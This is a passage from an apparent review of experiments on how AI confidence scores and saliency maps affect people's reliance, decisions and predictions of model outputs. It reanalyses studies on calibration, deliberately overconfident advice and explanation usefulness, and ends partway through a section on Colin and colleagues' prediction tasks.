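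The extra switching suggests that the display influenced operators beyond what they could see of the robot's driving. Their choices of mode also improved, so many of the extra switches were probably justified. Showing that operators follow the display even when the robot's behaviour contradicts it would require a different test, in which displayed confidence fell while the robot kept working normally.

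The findings on trust are less consistent. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, states that status feedback can improve trust in a robot, whereas Yanco reports no difference in trust. According to the Grantome report, operators also trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. If so, higher trust can be a sign of poor awareness, and the improvement in operators' choices is a better reason to show the robot's confidence.

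Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That would reduce operators' workload, but they would have to assume the robot is working whenever they get no warning. A failure the robot does not detect would look the same as normal operation, much as an error in a field marked green looked the same as a correct entry on Rukzio and colleagues' web forms.

### The same idea in a slower decision

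Price tested confidence displays on a decision without physical danger. People chose a prescription drug plan with the help of an automated recommendation, and they could agree with it, disagree, or look more closely at the data first. Price compared several ways of displaying confidence, including facial expressions, with a control condition that had no confidence display. Neither trust nor performance differed between the conditions.

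Confidence displays may still help in slow decisions, despite this null result. Participants received feedback after each choice, so they could learn how reliable the system was without the display, and Price suspects they may have relied on that instead. They could also check a recommendation against the plan data. A pilot in icing conditions has less opportunity to do either before the aircraft stalls, which may be why updated confidence made a difference in the simulator. Price concludes that a confidence display's value may depend on the type of decision, and that designers should test one against a control group before adopting it.

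## Confidence scores beside a model's advice, when accurate and when wrong

Price's drug-plan task resembles many everyday uses of decision support because the user has time, can look at the data and may already have an opinion. In most experiments on this kind of decision, participants answer a question, see a model's answer with or without a confidence score, and then give a final answer. Researchers can compare the two answers to measure reliance (how often people switch to the model's answer) and decision accuracy.

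### Better-directed reliance without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person had a high or low income. The participants and the model were about equally accurate on their own. Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. The scores therefore led them to rely more on the predictions most likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, but they measured reliance, since switching is a behaviour.

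However, final decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants had too little knowledge that the model lacked, and that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. A second experiment tested explanations of individual predictions, but it had only nine participants, too few to show much.

An invented example shows how an accurate confidence score can fail to help someone whose errors overlap with the model's. A model and two people, Anna and Ben, each judge the same 100 incomes. The model's confidence is high in 60 cases and low in 40. Anna and Ben are equally accurate alone, but Anna tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the model, while Ben makes his on different ones. Both use the score sensibly, taking the model's answer when its confidence is high and their own when it is low.

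| Correct answers | High confidence (60 cases) | Low confidence (40 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Anna alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Ben alone | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Anna using the score | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Ben using the score | 54 | 34 | 88 |

Anna gets 76 right, the same number she would have got by ignoring the scores and accepting every answer. Ben follows the same rule and gets 12 more right than the model.

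Someone who chooses between their own answer and the model's can be right only if at least one of the two is right. Joint accuracy therefore cannot exceed

1 − P(both wrong)

If Anna is wrong on every case the model gets wrong, this limit is 76%, and no display can raise it. If her errors and the model's were independent, both would be wrong in 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2% of cases, and the limit would be 92.8%. When both are wrong on a two-option question, they give the same answer, so Anna sees no disagreement that might prompt her to look again. Participants in the handwriting study didn't face this limit, because they could compare every letter with the original.

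### What users already know about the model

A confidence score on a single prediction is one of several clues to how good a model is. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared three such clues by giving different groups of participants models that varied in confidence, in stated accuracy on earlier data and in how often they turned out to be right. Participants predicted whether each of 40 people who had been on a speed date wanted to see their date again. They answered alone, then saw the model's prediction with a confidence score and gave a final answer.

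The model's confidence affected participants' beliefs about its accuracy more than their behaviour. In one of Rechkemmer and Yin's analyses, confidence explained 11% of the variation in how likely participants thought the model was to be right (p < 0.001). It had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the model (p = 0.160) or switched to its answer (p = 0.080), or on how much they said they trusted it (p = 0.973). Stated accuracy significantly affected all four measures, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement and switching, so its effect on behaviour differed only slightly from that of confidence.

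Rechkemmer and Yin's results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the two experiments varied confidence differently. Zhang and colleagues compared high-confidence and low-confidence predictions from the same model, which lets a user choose which ones to follow. Rechkemmer and Yin compared a generally confident model with a less confident one, and a user who sees only one of these models learns little about which of its predictions to doubt.

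Once participants had seen the model's results, its observed accuracy had a larger effect than its confidence on everything except their belief that it was right. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may give too much weight to a short track record. Over 20 cases, a model that is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The effect of a score may also depend on how good the model is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to sort 192 distorted photographs each into 16 categories. Each person worked with one of three classifiers. About half saw only the classifier's top label, while the others saw its confidence in all 16 labels as shades of green. The table shows the effect of displaying confidence.

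| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | no significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 14% higher | 30% lower |

With these odds, someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would lose between four and five percentage points of accuracy with the worst classifier and gain two with the best. Confidence displays led people to change their answers more often when the advice was poor and less often when it was good.

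Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's scores misled people because the scores were also the least well calibrated, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effects of calibration and accuracy. The shading also revealed the classifier's second and third choices, so participants with a poor classifier had more wrong labels to switch to. Some of the harm may have come from those extra suggestions rather than the confidence levels.

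### Displays that people like

*Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) compared three confidence displays with a control interface that had none. Each of the 74 participants used all four interfaces, reviewing a classifier's labels for 160 images in total, half of them cropped and blurred. Participants rated their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100 after each image and either kept or replaced the label.

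| Interface | Average trust | Labels accepted | Seconds per image | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Bar graph of the five likeliest labels | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |
| Label in red, yellow or green | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |

The differences in trust were not significant (p = 0.18), although 93% of participants preferred an interface that showed confidence. The most popular display was also the slowest to use.

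Ingram and colleagues found no sign that the displays helped people accept more of the correct labels and fewer of the wrong ones. They also found no increase in trust, but this need not count against the displays. The classifier was wrong on half the images, so more trust across the board would have been a mistake.

Participants could see for themselves whether a label fitted a clear image, which left little room for improvement. They accepted 87% of correct labels and only 7% of wrong ones. On unclear images they accepted 60% of correct labels and 31% of wrong ones, so better information could have helped, but the confidence displays made no detectable difference. Users' liking for a display is weak evidence that it helps them, as it was with the drivers who approved of poorly matched warnings.

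### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of wrong confidence scores in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They simulated an AI system and decided in advance which answers it would be confident about. Their 184 participants first solved each of 20 logic puzzles alone, choosing from five possible answers. They then saw the system's answer with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The system was right on ten of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time.

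Fregosi and colleagues call advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had calibrated advice, seven had miscalibrated advice, and five had advice with medium confidence. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated advice (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated advice (0 to 4).

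A perfectly calibrated system is still wrong on one in ten of the outputs it marks 90%, and Fregosi and colleagues would call each of those errors miscalibrated. Their results therefore show what happens when a confidence level is misleading in a particular case.

They also calculated two ratios. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it.

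| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (wrong advice) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (right advice) | 5.96 | 0.53 |

When participants started with a correct answer and received wrong advice, they gave up their answer about 12% of the time if the advice had low confidence and about 32% of the time if it had high confidence. Low confidence had an even stronger effect when the advice was correct. Participants who started with a wrong answer rejected correct, low-confidence advice about six times as often as they accepted it.

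Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match. A simpler explanation is that they followed the confidence level whether or not it was warranted. When advice is wrong, miscalibrated confidence is the same as high confidence, so both comparisons give the same automation bias of 0.46.

The experiment had no condition without confidence levels, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with the advice alone. The calibrated and miscalibrated conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point gap could reflect the puzzles' difficulty. Still, *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* compared two whole systems and found a difference in the same direction. Its 130 participants, who monitored an image-sorting task, did better with a model whose confidence tracked its accuracy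 than with one whose confidence was always high.

### What an overconfident score costs

The checking rule from the first section can be used to estimate how much time such mistakes waste. Suppose again that an error wastes 15 minutes and a check takes 2, so users should check any output with less than an 87% chance of being right. The system displays 0.95 on outputs that are right only 70% of the time. A user who believes the score expects to lose 0.05 × 15 minutes, or 45 seconds, by accepting one, and so doesn't check it. The true expected loss is 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 minutes, which is 2.5 minutes more than a check would have taken.

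In general, when the displayed score is above the cut-off and the true accuracy p is below it,

extra cost of overconfidence = (1 − p) × E − C

When the score is too low instead, the user makes a check that wasn't worthwhile:

extra cost of underconfidence = C − (1 − p) × E

The first loss can be as high as E − C, which is 13 minutes here, while the second is at most C, the 2 minutes that a check takes. Overconfidence can therefore do much more damage than underconfidence when an error wastes much more time than a check takes.

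If a user's checks catch only half the errors, the overconfident score in the example loses the user only 0.5 × 0.30 × 15 − 2 = 0.25 minutes per output. An underconfident score can do more harm than a wasted check if it leads the user to replace a right answer with a wrong one, as happened to the participants who rejected right advice in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment.

### Scores adjusted to how people read probabilities

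Even an accurate score can fail to help people if they don't take the number at face value. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to forecast rain and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. A standard correction reduced calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for the rain network and from 0.064 to 0.006 for the loan network. In the rain experiment, 150 people rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people played the part of loan officers. Each participant worked through 20 cases with one version of the scores and learned the outcome after each case.

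Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. But correlation, the measure used, is not well suited to detecting the benefits of calibration. For example, someone who always cancels plans more readily when the forecast chance of rain is 90% than when it is 60% will show a strong correlation, whether it rains on 90% or only 70% of the days with a 90% forecast.

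The researchers also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. With this value, people treat a stated 90% like 79%, and a stated 10% like 17%. The correction runs the formula backwards, so the system should display about 90% when the true probability is 79%.

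In both experiments, people's decisions followed the calibrated and corrected scores significantly more closely than scores that were only calibrated. More extreme numbers alone don't explain this, because another group saw similar numbers with outcomes chosen at random, and its decisions followed the scores less closely. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the versions of the scores, except for the one with random outcomes.

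People who agree with a model more often are relying on it more, but they aren't necessarily making better decisions. Nizri and colleagues didn't show that people with the corrected scores cancelled the right activities or approved the right loans. The corrected scores are also no longer calibrated, since outputs marked 90% would be right only 79% of the time. A user who takes the number literally when applying the checking rule would skip checks that are worth making.

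### Deliberately overconfident advice

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether showing people advice with exaggerated confidence can improve their decisions. Participants answered two-option questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI model.

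This advice was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone. Yet participants changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a two-stage model of human behaviour, which predicts whether a person will change their response after seeing the advice and, if so, by how much. They then searched for the version of the confidence scores that would produce the best final answers. The best version recommended the same option but sharply raised the lowest confidence levels, because people rarely changed their response when the advice came with low confidence.

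This can work when the advice is more accurate than the user. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, the advice is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. On two-option questions, they disagree 36% of the time, and the advice is right in about 71% of those disagreements. If the person switches to the advice in half of the disagreements, regardless of which side is right, their final accuracy is 77.5%. If more confident advice raises that share to 70%, their accuracy rises to 80.5%. Always following the advice would raise it to 85%.

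In this example, the gain comes from people relying on the advice more, not from judging better when to rely on it. If the advice were less accurate than the person, the same exaggeration would make the person less accurate.

The experimental results were broadly consistent with this explanation. In the United States, with 50 people per task, exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy in nearly all tasks, and by more where the advice was more accurate. In Britain, with 50 new participants for each of two tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was significant when Vodrahalli and colleagues combined the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

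Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the confidence of all the advice, most of which was right, so the added persuasion usually helped the user, whereas Fregosi and colleagues, who found harm, gave high confidence to selected wrong answers.

Exaggerated scores are also dishonest, because users who see 90% on advice that is right 75% of the time are misled, even if their decisions improve on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this objection and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

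Exaggerating the scores also has practical problems. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had no chance to notice the exaggeration. People who use a system for months might notice and discount its scores, much as the drivers in the earlier experiment seemed to discount warnings that were often false. The exaggeration also suits an average user, but someone for whom an error would be unusually serious needs the true probability to decide what to check.

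### Scores fitted to the user's own confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proposes a way to make confidence scores more useful while keeping them accurate. It starts from a weakness in ordinary calibration, which holds on average over all cases but can fail within the cases where the user feels confident or within those where the user feels doubtful.

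In an invented example, a doctor has either a low or a high suspicion that a patient will benefit from a treatment, and a model then gives a score of 0.4 or 0.6. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows the share of patients in each who would benefit.

| Doctor's own suspicion | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Both together | 0.40 | 0.60 |

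The bottom row shows that the scores are perfectly calibrated. If wrongly treating and wrongly not treating are equally bad, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of benefit is above one half. When the doctor is already suspicious about a patient, this means treating at a score of 0.4 but not at 0.6, the reverse of how a sensible person would read the score. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as the score rises can decide correctly for at most 70% of these patients, whereas the ideal decisions would be correct for 77.5%.

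Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations of this kind, in which calibrated scores prevent a rational user from making the best decisions. They call scores human-aligned if the chance of a positive outcome never falls when the user's confidence and the score both rise or stay the same. The size of the worst violation is the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | a, h) − P(Y = 1 | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

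Here a is the score, h is the user's own confidence, and Y = 1 is the positive outcome. In the example, the largest violation is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50, between a doubtful doctor and a suspicious doctor who both see a score of 0.6.

Their remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The suspicious doctor would then see 0.70 or 0.35, and the doubtful one 0.10 or 0.85. Every displayed number is a true frequency, so the objection to exaggerated scores doesn't apply. But users have to report their own confidence before seeing the model's, and calibration requires enough past cases at each level.

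As a first test, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers to the four kinds of question that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. People with advice did better than people alone in every task, but they beat the advice only in the city task, where alignment was best. A pattern across four tasks could have many causes, and the researchers ask readers to treat it with caution.

Their follow-up, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw a model's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. Three groups had equally well-calibrated scores but different degrees of alignment, which the researchers controlled by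 biasing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the score implied, players tended to see too many black ones.

Players in the two groups with better-aligned scores corrected a first guess that was not the best one more often, by at least 15 percentage points. However, these groups also saw different selections of cards, so alignment was not the only difference.

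A fourth group, which provides the cleaner test, saw cards biased as in the least aligned group, but with scores recalibrated on data from 302 other players. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the player's first guess had been the best one and weak when it hadn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain if more data or finer adjustments reduce the alignment error further.

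## One experiment that tested scores and saliency maps together

In the experiments described so far, users saw a confidence level with an output that they had to accept, check or replace. Users may also want to predict what a system will do with a new case. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps and classification scores help them do so. For the main measure, participants studied examples of a network's past outputs and then predicted its output for a new photograph. The experiment did not measure reliance, decision accuracy or trust in the network.

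### Maps and scores for the examples only

The experiment used VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network. The researchers trained it further on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 19,714 photographs of everyday objects. They kept its performance below the best available to see whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

The 64 participants all had a technical background, such as a degree in computing or engineering. They received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction. The researchers divided them into four groups of 16, which saw maps and scores, maps only, scores only, or neither. This factorial design uses every participant to test the effects of both maps and scores. For example, the 32 people who saw maps can be compared with the 32 who did not, and half of each set also saw scores.

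Each participant made 14 predictions, seven about cats and seven about horses. For each one, they saw a test photograph and 12 examples from the network's training photographs. Six examples were true positives, three were false negatives (missed animals) and three were false positives (false alarms).

The map groups also saw a saliency map beside each example. The maps were made by relevance propagation, which divides the network's score among the pixels. The score groups saw a bar chart of the ten highest scores, with the detection thresholds marked.

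Participants saw the test photograph without maps or scores. They had to work out from the examples what the network responded to, then judge whether the new photograph contained it. The handwriting agent, by contrast, showed its confidence in the transcription the user was working with. A null result for scores in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about confidence displays of that kind.

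The researchers chose examples that the network itself treated as similar to the test photograph. Its second-to-last layer turns every picture into a list of numbers. If u and v are the lists for two pictures, their similarity is

(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The test photographs were a random selection of those with mid-range scores. In pilot studies, people had found high-scoring pictures easy to predict and those close to the threshold almost impossible.

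For each test photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the system was sensitive to and two or three they thought it ignored. They then predicted whether the system would detect the animal and rated their confidence in that prediction on a four-point scale.

### A small effect of maps and an uncertain effect of scores

People who saw maps made more correct predictions. The averages for scores come from *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment.

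| | Correct when shown | Correct when not shown | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 60.7% | 55.1% | F = 4.191, p = 0.045 |
| Classification scores | 60% | 56% | F = 1.938, p = 0.169 |
| Interaction of the two | – | – | F = 0.060, p = 0.807 |

The experiment found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of what the AI system would do, but it found no such effect for confidence scores.

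The maps raised the average number of correct predictions per person from 7.7 to 8.5 out of 14, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 11 percentage points, so the true benefit could be negligible or about twice what the researchers observed.

A further calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large an effect the experiment could reliably find. Each comparison had 32 people per side, and individual results had a standard deviation of about 11 points:

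standard error = 11 × √(1/32 + 1/32) ≈ 2.75 points

difference found 80% of the time ≈ 2.8 × 2.75 ≈ 7.7 points

The multiplier of 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detection. The true difference would therefore have to be nearly 8 points for the experiment to detect it reliably. If maps add 5.6 points, about half of repetitions of this experiment would find no significant effect. An observed difference had to be at least about 5.5 points to be significant, so a significant result from an experiment this size is likely to overstate the benefit.

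Scores had about two-thirds the effect of maps. The difference was less than 2 points and could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that maps are more useful than scores.

The interaction test measures whether maps help more or less when people also see scores. It showed no evidence of either, but it compares groups of only 16, which doubles the standard error, so the data are compatible with an interaction of nearly 10 points in either direction.

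### Why a constant answer would have done better

The network had detected the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs, six times correctly and four times falsely. Someone who answered "detected" every time would have scored 71.4%. This figure is also calculated from the design, not reported in the paper. That person would have earned a £5 bonus without learning anything about the network, while the average participant with maps earned about £4.25. Participants did not know the proportion in the test, but they had a hint from the examples, where the network had detected the animal in nine of every 12.

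Participants apparently tended to predict what they could see for themselves. They predicted that the network would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right on only 42.9% of the test photographs. Discussing similar results from other experiments, Alqaraawi suggests that people may replace a hard question (does the network recognise a horse here?) with an easier one (do I recognise a horse here?). Since participants could see whether a photograph contained the animal, predicting the output amounted to predicting whether the network would be right. Müller's review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), accordingly lists the experiment among those on predicting a model's accuracy.

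This habit works only when the network is right. Across all 64 participants, accuracy was 79.4% on true positives, 46.9% on false positives and 36.7% on false negatives.

The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures for the errors, 49.2% for false positives and 43.8% for false negatives. It describes both as "well below chance level", although 49.2% is practically the same as guessing. The preceding sentence is about performance with maps, so these figures probably describe only the 32 people who saw maps. If so, subtraction gives the results for the other 32, and all the totals agree with the published averages.

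| | True positives (6) | False positives (4) | False negatives (4) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps shown | 79.7% | 49.2% | 43.8% | 60.7% |
| Maps not shown | 79.2% | 44.5% | 29.7% | 55.1% |
| Everyone | 79.4% | 46.9% | 36.7% | 57.9% |
| Always "detected" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Say what the picture contains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.9% |

In this reconstruction, saliency maps made almost no difference to people's predictions about pictures the network got right. The groups that saw maps made 25 more correct predictions in total than the groups that didn't, and 18 of those 25 were about animals the network had missed.

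The reconstruction also provides a fairer test of understanding than the percentage correct, which can be high even for someone who always gives the same answer. Participants with maps predicted a detection for 67.5% of the pictures where the network made one and for 56.3% of those where it did not. Participants without maps did so for 65.3% and 70.3%, so their predictions did not distinguish the two kinds of picture. Maps seem to have helped people tell them apart a little.

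These differences between kinds of error are tentative. Only four photographs were false negatives, so one or two of them could account for most of the gain. Alqaraawi and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the separate outcomes, because they had not fully balanced the order of the tasks and had included no true negatives (photographs in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent).

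### Noticing features without predicting much better

Maps had a much larger effect on the features that people named in their written answers about what the network was sensitive to. Two of the researchers sorted these features into two groups. The first was features with a location that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or the animal's outline, and the second was general attributes such as colour, background, blur and lighting. They then calculated each participant's share of features from the first group. Someone who named ears, outline and background would have a share of two-thirds.

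This share averaged 83.9% among people who saw maps and 54.6% among those who did not (F = 23.427, p < 0.01). Scores had no significant effect on it (p = 0.244). For horses, people who saw maps named legs, outline, tail and belly much more often, and colour and background less often. The analysis covers 62 people and excludes two who misunderstood the question. The researchers also left out all answers to the question about ignored features because too many people had misread it.

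Whether people saw maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in which features they named, but only 6% of the variation in how well they predicted. People evidently looked at the maps and learned something from them, so inattention cannot explain why their predictions improved so little.

The share of localisable features shows how many of the features people named have a location, not whether the network used them, so it does not measure how well people understood the network. The researchers had no independent list of what the network used. A participant who named a horse's legs could have been right about the network or could have just repeated what the maps highlighted.

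Even a correct observation helps only if the viewer can apply it to the new picture. Some participants did this in an earlier experiment in Alqaraawi's thesis. The maps for horses tended to highlight the legs, and one test photograph showed a horse whose legs were out of view. Twelve people who had seen maps correctly predicted that the network would miss the horse, and gave the hidden legs as their reason. Four people without maps wrongly expected the network to detect the horse because its face was visible.

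Maps did not make participants more confident in their predictions. Confidence was similar in all four groups (p = 0.770), with a median rating of "slightly confident". The maps therefore didn't give people a false sense of understanding or make them feel that they understood the network better.

### Why the maps helped so little

Alqaraawi and colleagues give several reasons. The first is that saliency maps don't measure a feature's importance in a way that carries over to new pictures. A map can show that a horse's legs counted towards a detection, but not how far the score would fall without them or whether a clear outline would make up for their absence. The horse in a new picture may also be larger or facing another way.

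In a later experiment in the thesis, people saw the map for the same picture whose score they had to predict, so they didn't need to carry anything over from other pictures. The 144 participants were split into six groups, each with a different kind of map. They chose one of five levels for the score, first without the map and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, compared with 20% for guessing. One group's "map" showed only the edges in the picture and used no information from the network, but this group also improved significantly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from answering the same question a second time.

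The same participants also had to say which part of the animal would lower the score the most if it were covered. Only one kind of map led to better answers than the edge drawing. Alqaraawi had made it by covering each body part in turn and recording how much the score changed, which is almost exactly what participants had to predict. The standard methods, including relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, did no better than the drawing. This supports the view that ordinary maps do not show people how much each part matters.

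Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding a measure of how sensitive the network is in general to a concept, such as stripes for the label "zebra". They point to a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which also tested saliency maps. In that test, fifty people looked at maps for a network that relied much more on the image than on a caption. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

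However, stating each part's importance as a number may not be enough. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a scorecard for each of three image classifiers. Each card assigned points to coloured parts of the picture, and the classifier was supposed to answer "yes" when the total reached a threshold. The card for a school-bus classifier, for example, gave 4 points to each of three parts and 2 points to each of the other three, with a threshold of 5. After seeing six solved examples per classifier, participants predicted the answers for 24 new photographs.

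Participants matched the classifier on 60.4% of the photographs, whereas anyone applying the scorecards perfectly would have matched it on 87.5%. They knew the points but still had to recognise the parts in a new picture and judge whether each covered enough of it. This was harder because nobody had told them what object the classifier was looking for. The experiment had no group without scorecards, so it doesn't show how much the points helped.

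Alqaraawi and colleagues' second reason is that the map for a missed object is nearly blank. A quarter of the examples were misses, so participants could learn very little from those maps. Yet the reconstructed figures suggest that maps helped most with predicting misses. Both can be true if people learned from the other maps what had to be visible for the network to recognize an object, and then noticed that it was missing from a test photograph, as with the horse whose legs were hidden.

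The third reason is that maps cannot mark properties of the whole picture, such as brightness and contrast. In the earlier experiment, one participant without maps expected the network to recognise a bus from its side view and wheels. The wheels barely stood out against a black background, and the network missed the bus. A map that highlights wheels in other photographs could encourage the same mistake.

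Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from such properties, and the fall in mentions of colour and background is consistent with this. But their experiment cannot show that the shift did harm. To show that, the researchers would need test photographs in which they knew that lighting, for instance, had caused the error.

### How far the result extends

The two earlier experiments in the thesis found no benefit from maps. In the first, 20 people browsed a large set of classified photographs before predicting ten outputs, and they averaged 67% correct with maps and 65% without. The second had 64 participants and used four kinds of object, with examples chosen because their scores were similar to the test photograph's. Maps made no significant difference, and people who saw maps did slightly worse on photographs with mid-range scores (p = 0.26).

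Alqaraawi attributes the later improvement to the choice of visually similar examples. That is plausible, because a map of a similar picture is easier to apply to a new one. But the later experiment also used two kinds of object instead of four and required participants to list features before each prediction. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain the improvement. Because the two earlier results were null, this narrowly significant one (p = 0.045) is weaker evidence for maps than it would be alone.

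The experiment also tested only one network, one way of making maps and two kinds of animal, and all the participants had technical training. The session was short, and Alqaraawi and colleagues propose studies lasting days or weeks, in which people could explore many more pictures. The network got more than half of the test photographs wrong, a far higher share than users of a good classifier would see. The test included no true negatives, so "not detected" was the right prediction only when the network had missed an animal.

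The statistical test also treats the 14 photographs as fixed, so the p-value applies only to other people seeing the same pictures. It does not show that maps would help with different photographs of cats and horses. The benefit averaged less than one picture per person, so replacing a few photographs could plausibly remove or double it.

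## Three prediction tasks with different results for saliency maps

The small benefit of maps in the cat and horse experiment could have been specific to its pictures, its network or its kind of map. Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of map on three tasks, each with its own set of pictures. They measured how well people predicted a model's output, but not trust, reliance or decision accuracy. Maps helped a great deal on one task, somewhat on another and not at all on the third.

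### Learning with maps, predicting without them

The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants first had to pass a practice session on easy pictures and a quiz about the instructions. Each test also included a picture they had just studied, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Excluding everyone who failed a check left about 240 people per task. The results therefore describe attentive people who had already shown they could use a map in a simple case.

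Each person did one task in one of eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw a different kind of saliency map. A baseline group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the model.

Everyone completed three sessions. Each session began with five example pictures, shown with the model's output and, in most groups, a map. Participants then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures without maps. They could look back at the examples, so the test didn't depend on memory.

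The model always chose between two labels. In the two tasks with animals, the researchers picked examples so that the model was right on half of them. Someone who always predicted that the model would name the correct animal would therefore score about 50%. This avoids a weakness of the cat and horse experiment, in which answering "detected" every time beat the average participant.

Hiding the maps during the test keeps them from revealing the model's answer. If a method tinted the whole picture red when the model predicted "wolf" and blue when it predicted "husky", people who saw the tint would predict every answer correctly without knowing anything about how the model distinguishes the animals.

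The researchers gave the control group maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture, to check whether just any map would help. This group scored 3 percentage points lower than the baseline on one task, 2 higher on another and 4 lower on the third. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

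### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues express the benefit of an explanation as a ratio. After K examples,

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

They combine the three sessions into one Utility score by taking the area under the curve of these ratios. Dividing the average accuracies gives almost the same result, and it matches every published score to within 0.01. For Grad-CAM on pictures of huskies and wolves, the calculation is

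(77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1) / (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) = 247.4 / 184.8 ≈ 1.34

A score of 1 means no benefit. Here, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 82.5% of outputs correctly, compared with 61.6% for those who had seen no maps.

The highest possible Utility score depends on how well people do without help. Perfect predictions would give a Utility of 1.62 with a baseline of 61.6%, but only 1.11 with a baseline of 90%. Scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare without the underlying percentages.

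### Large gains, small gains and none

The tasks represent three reasons for wanting to understand a model:

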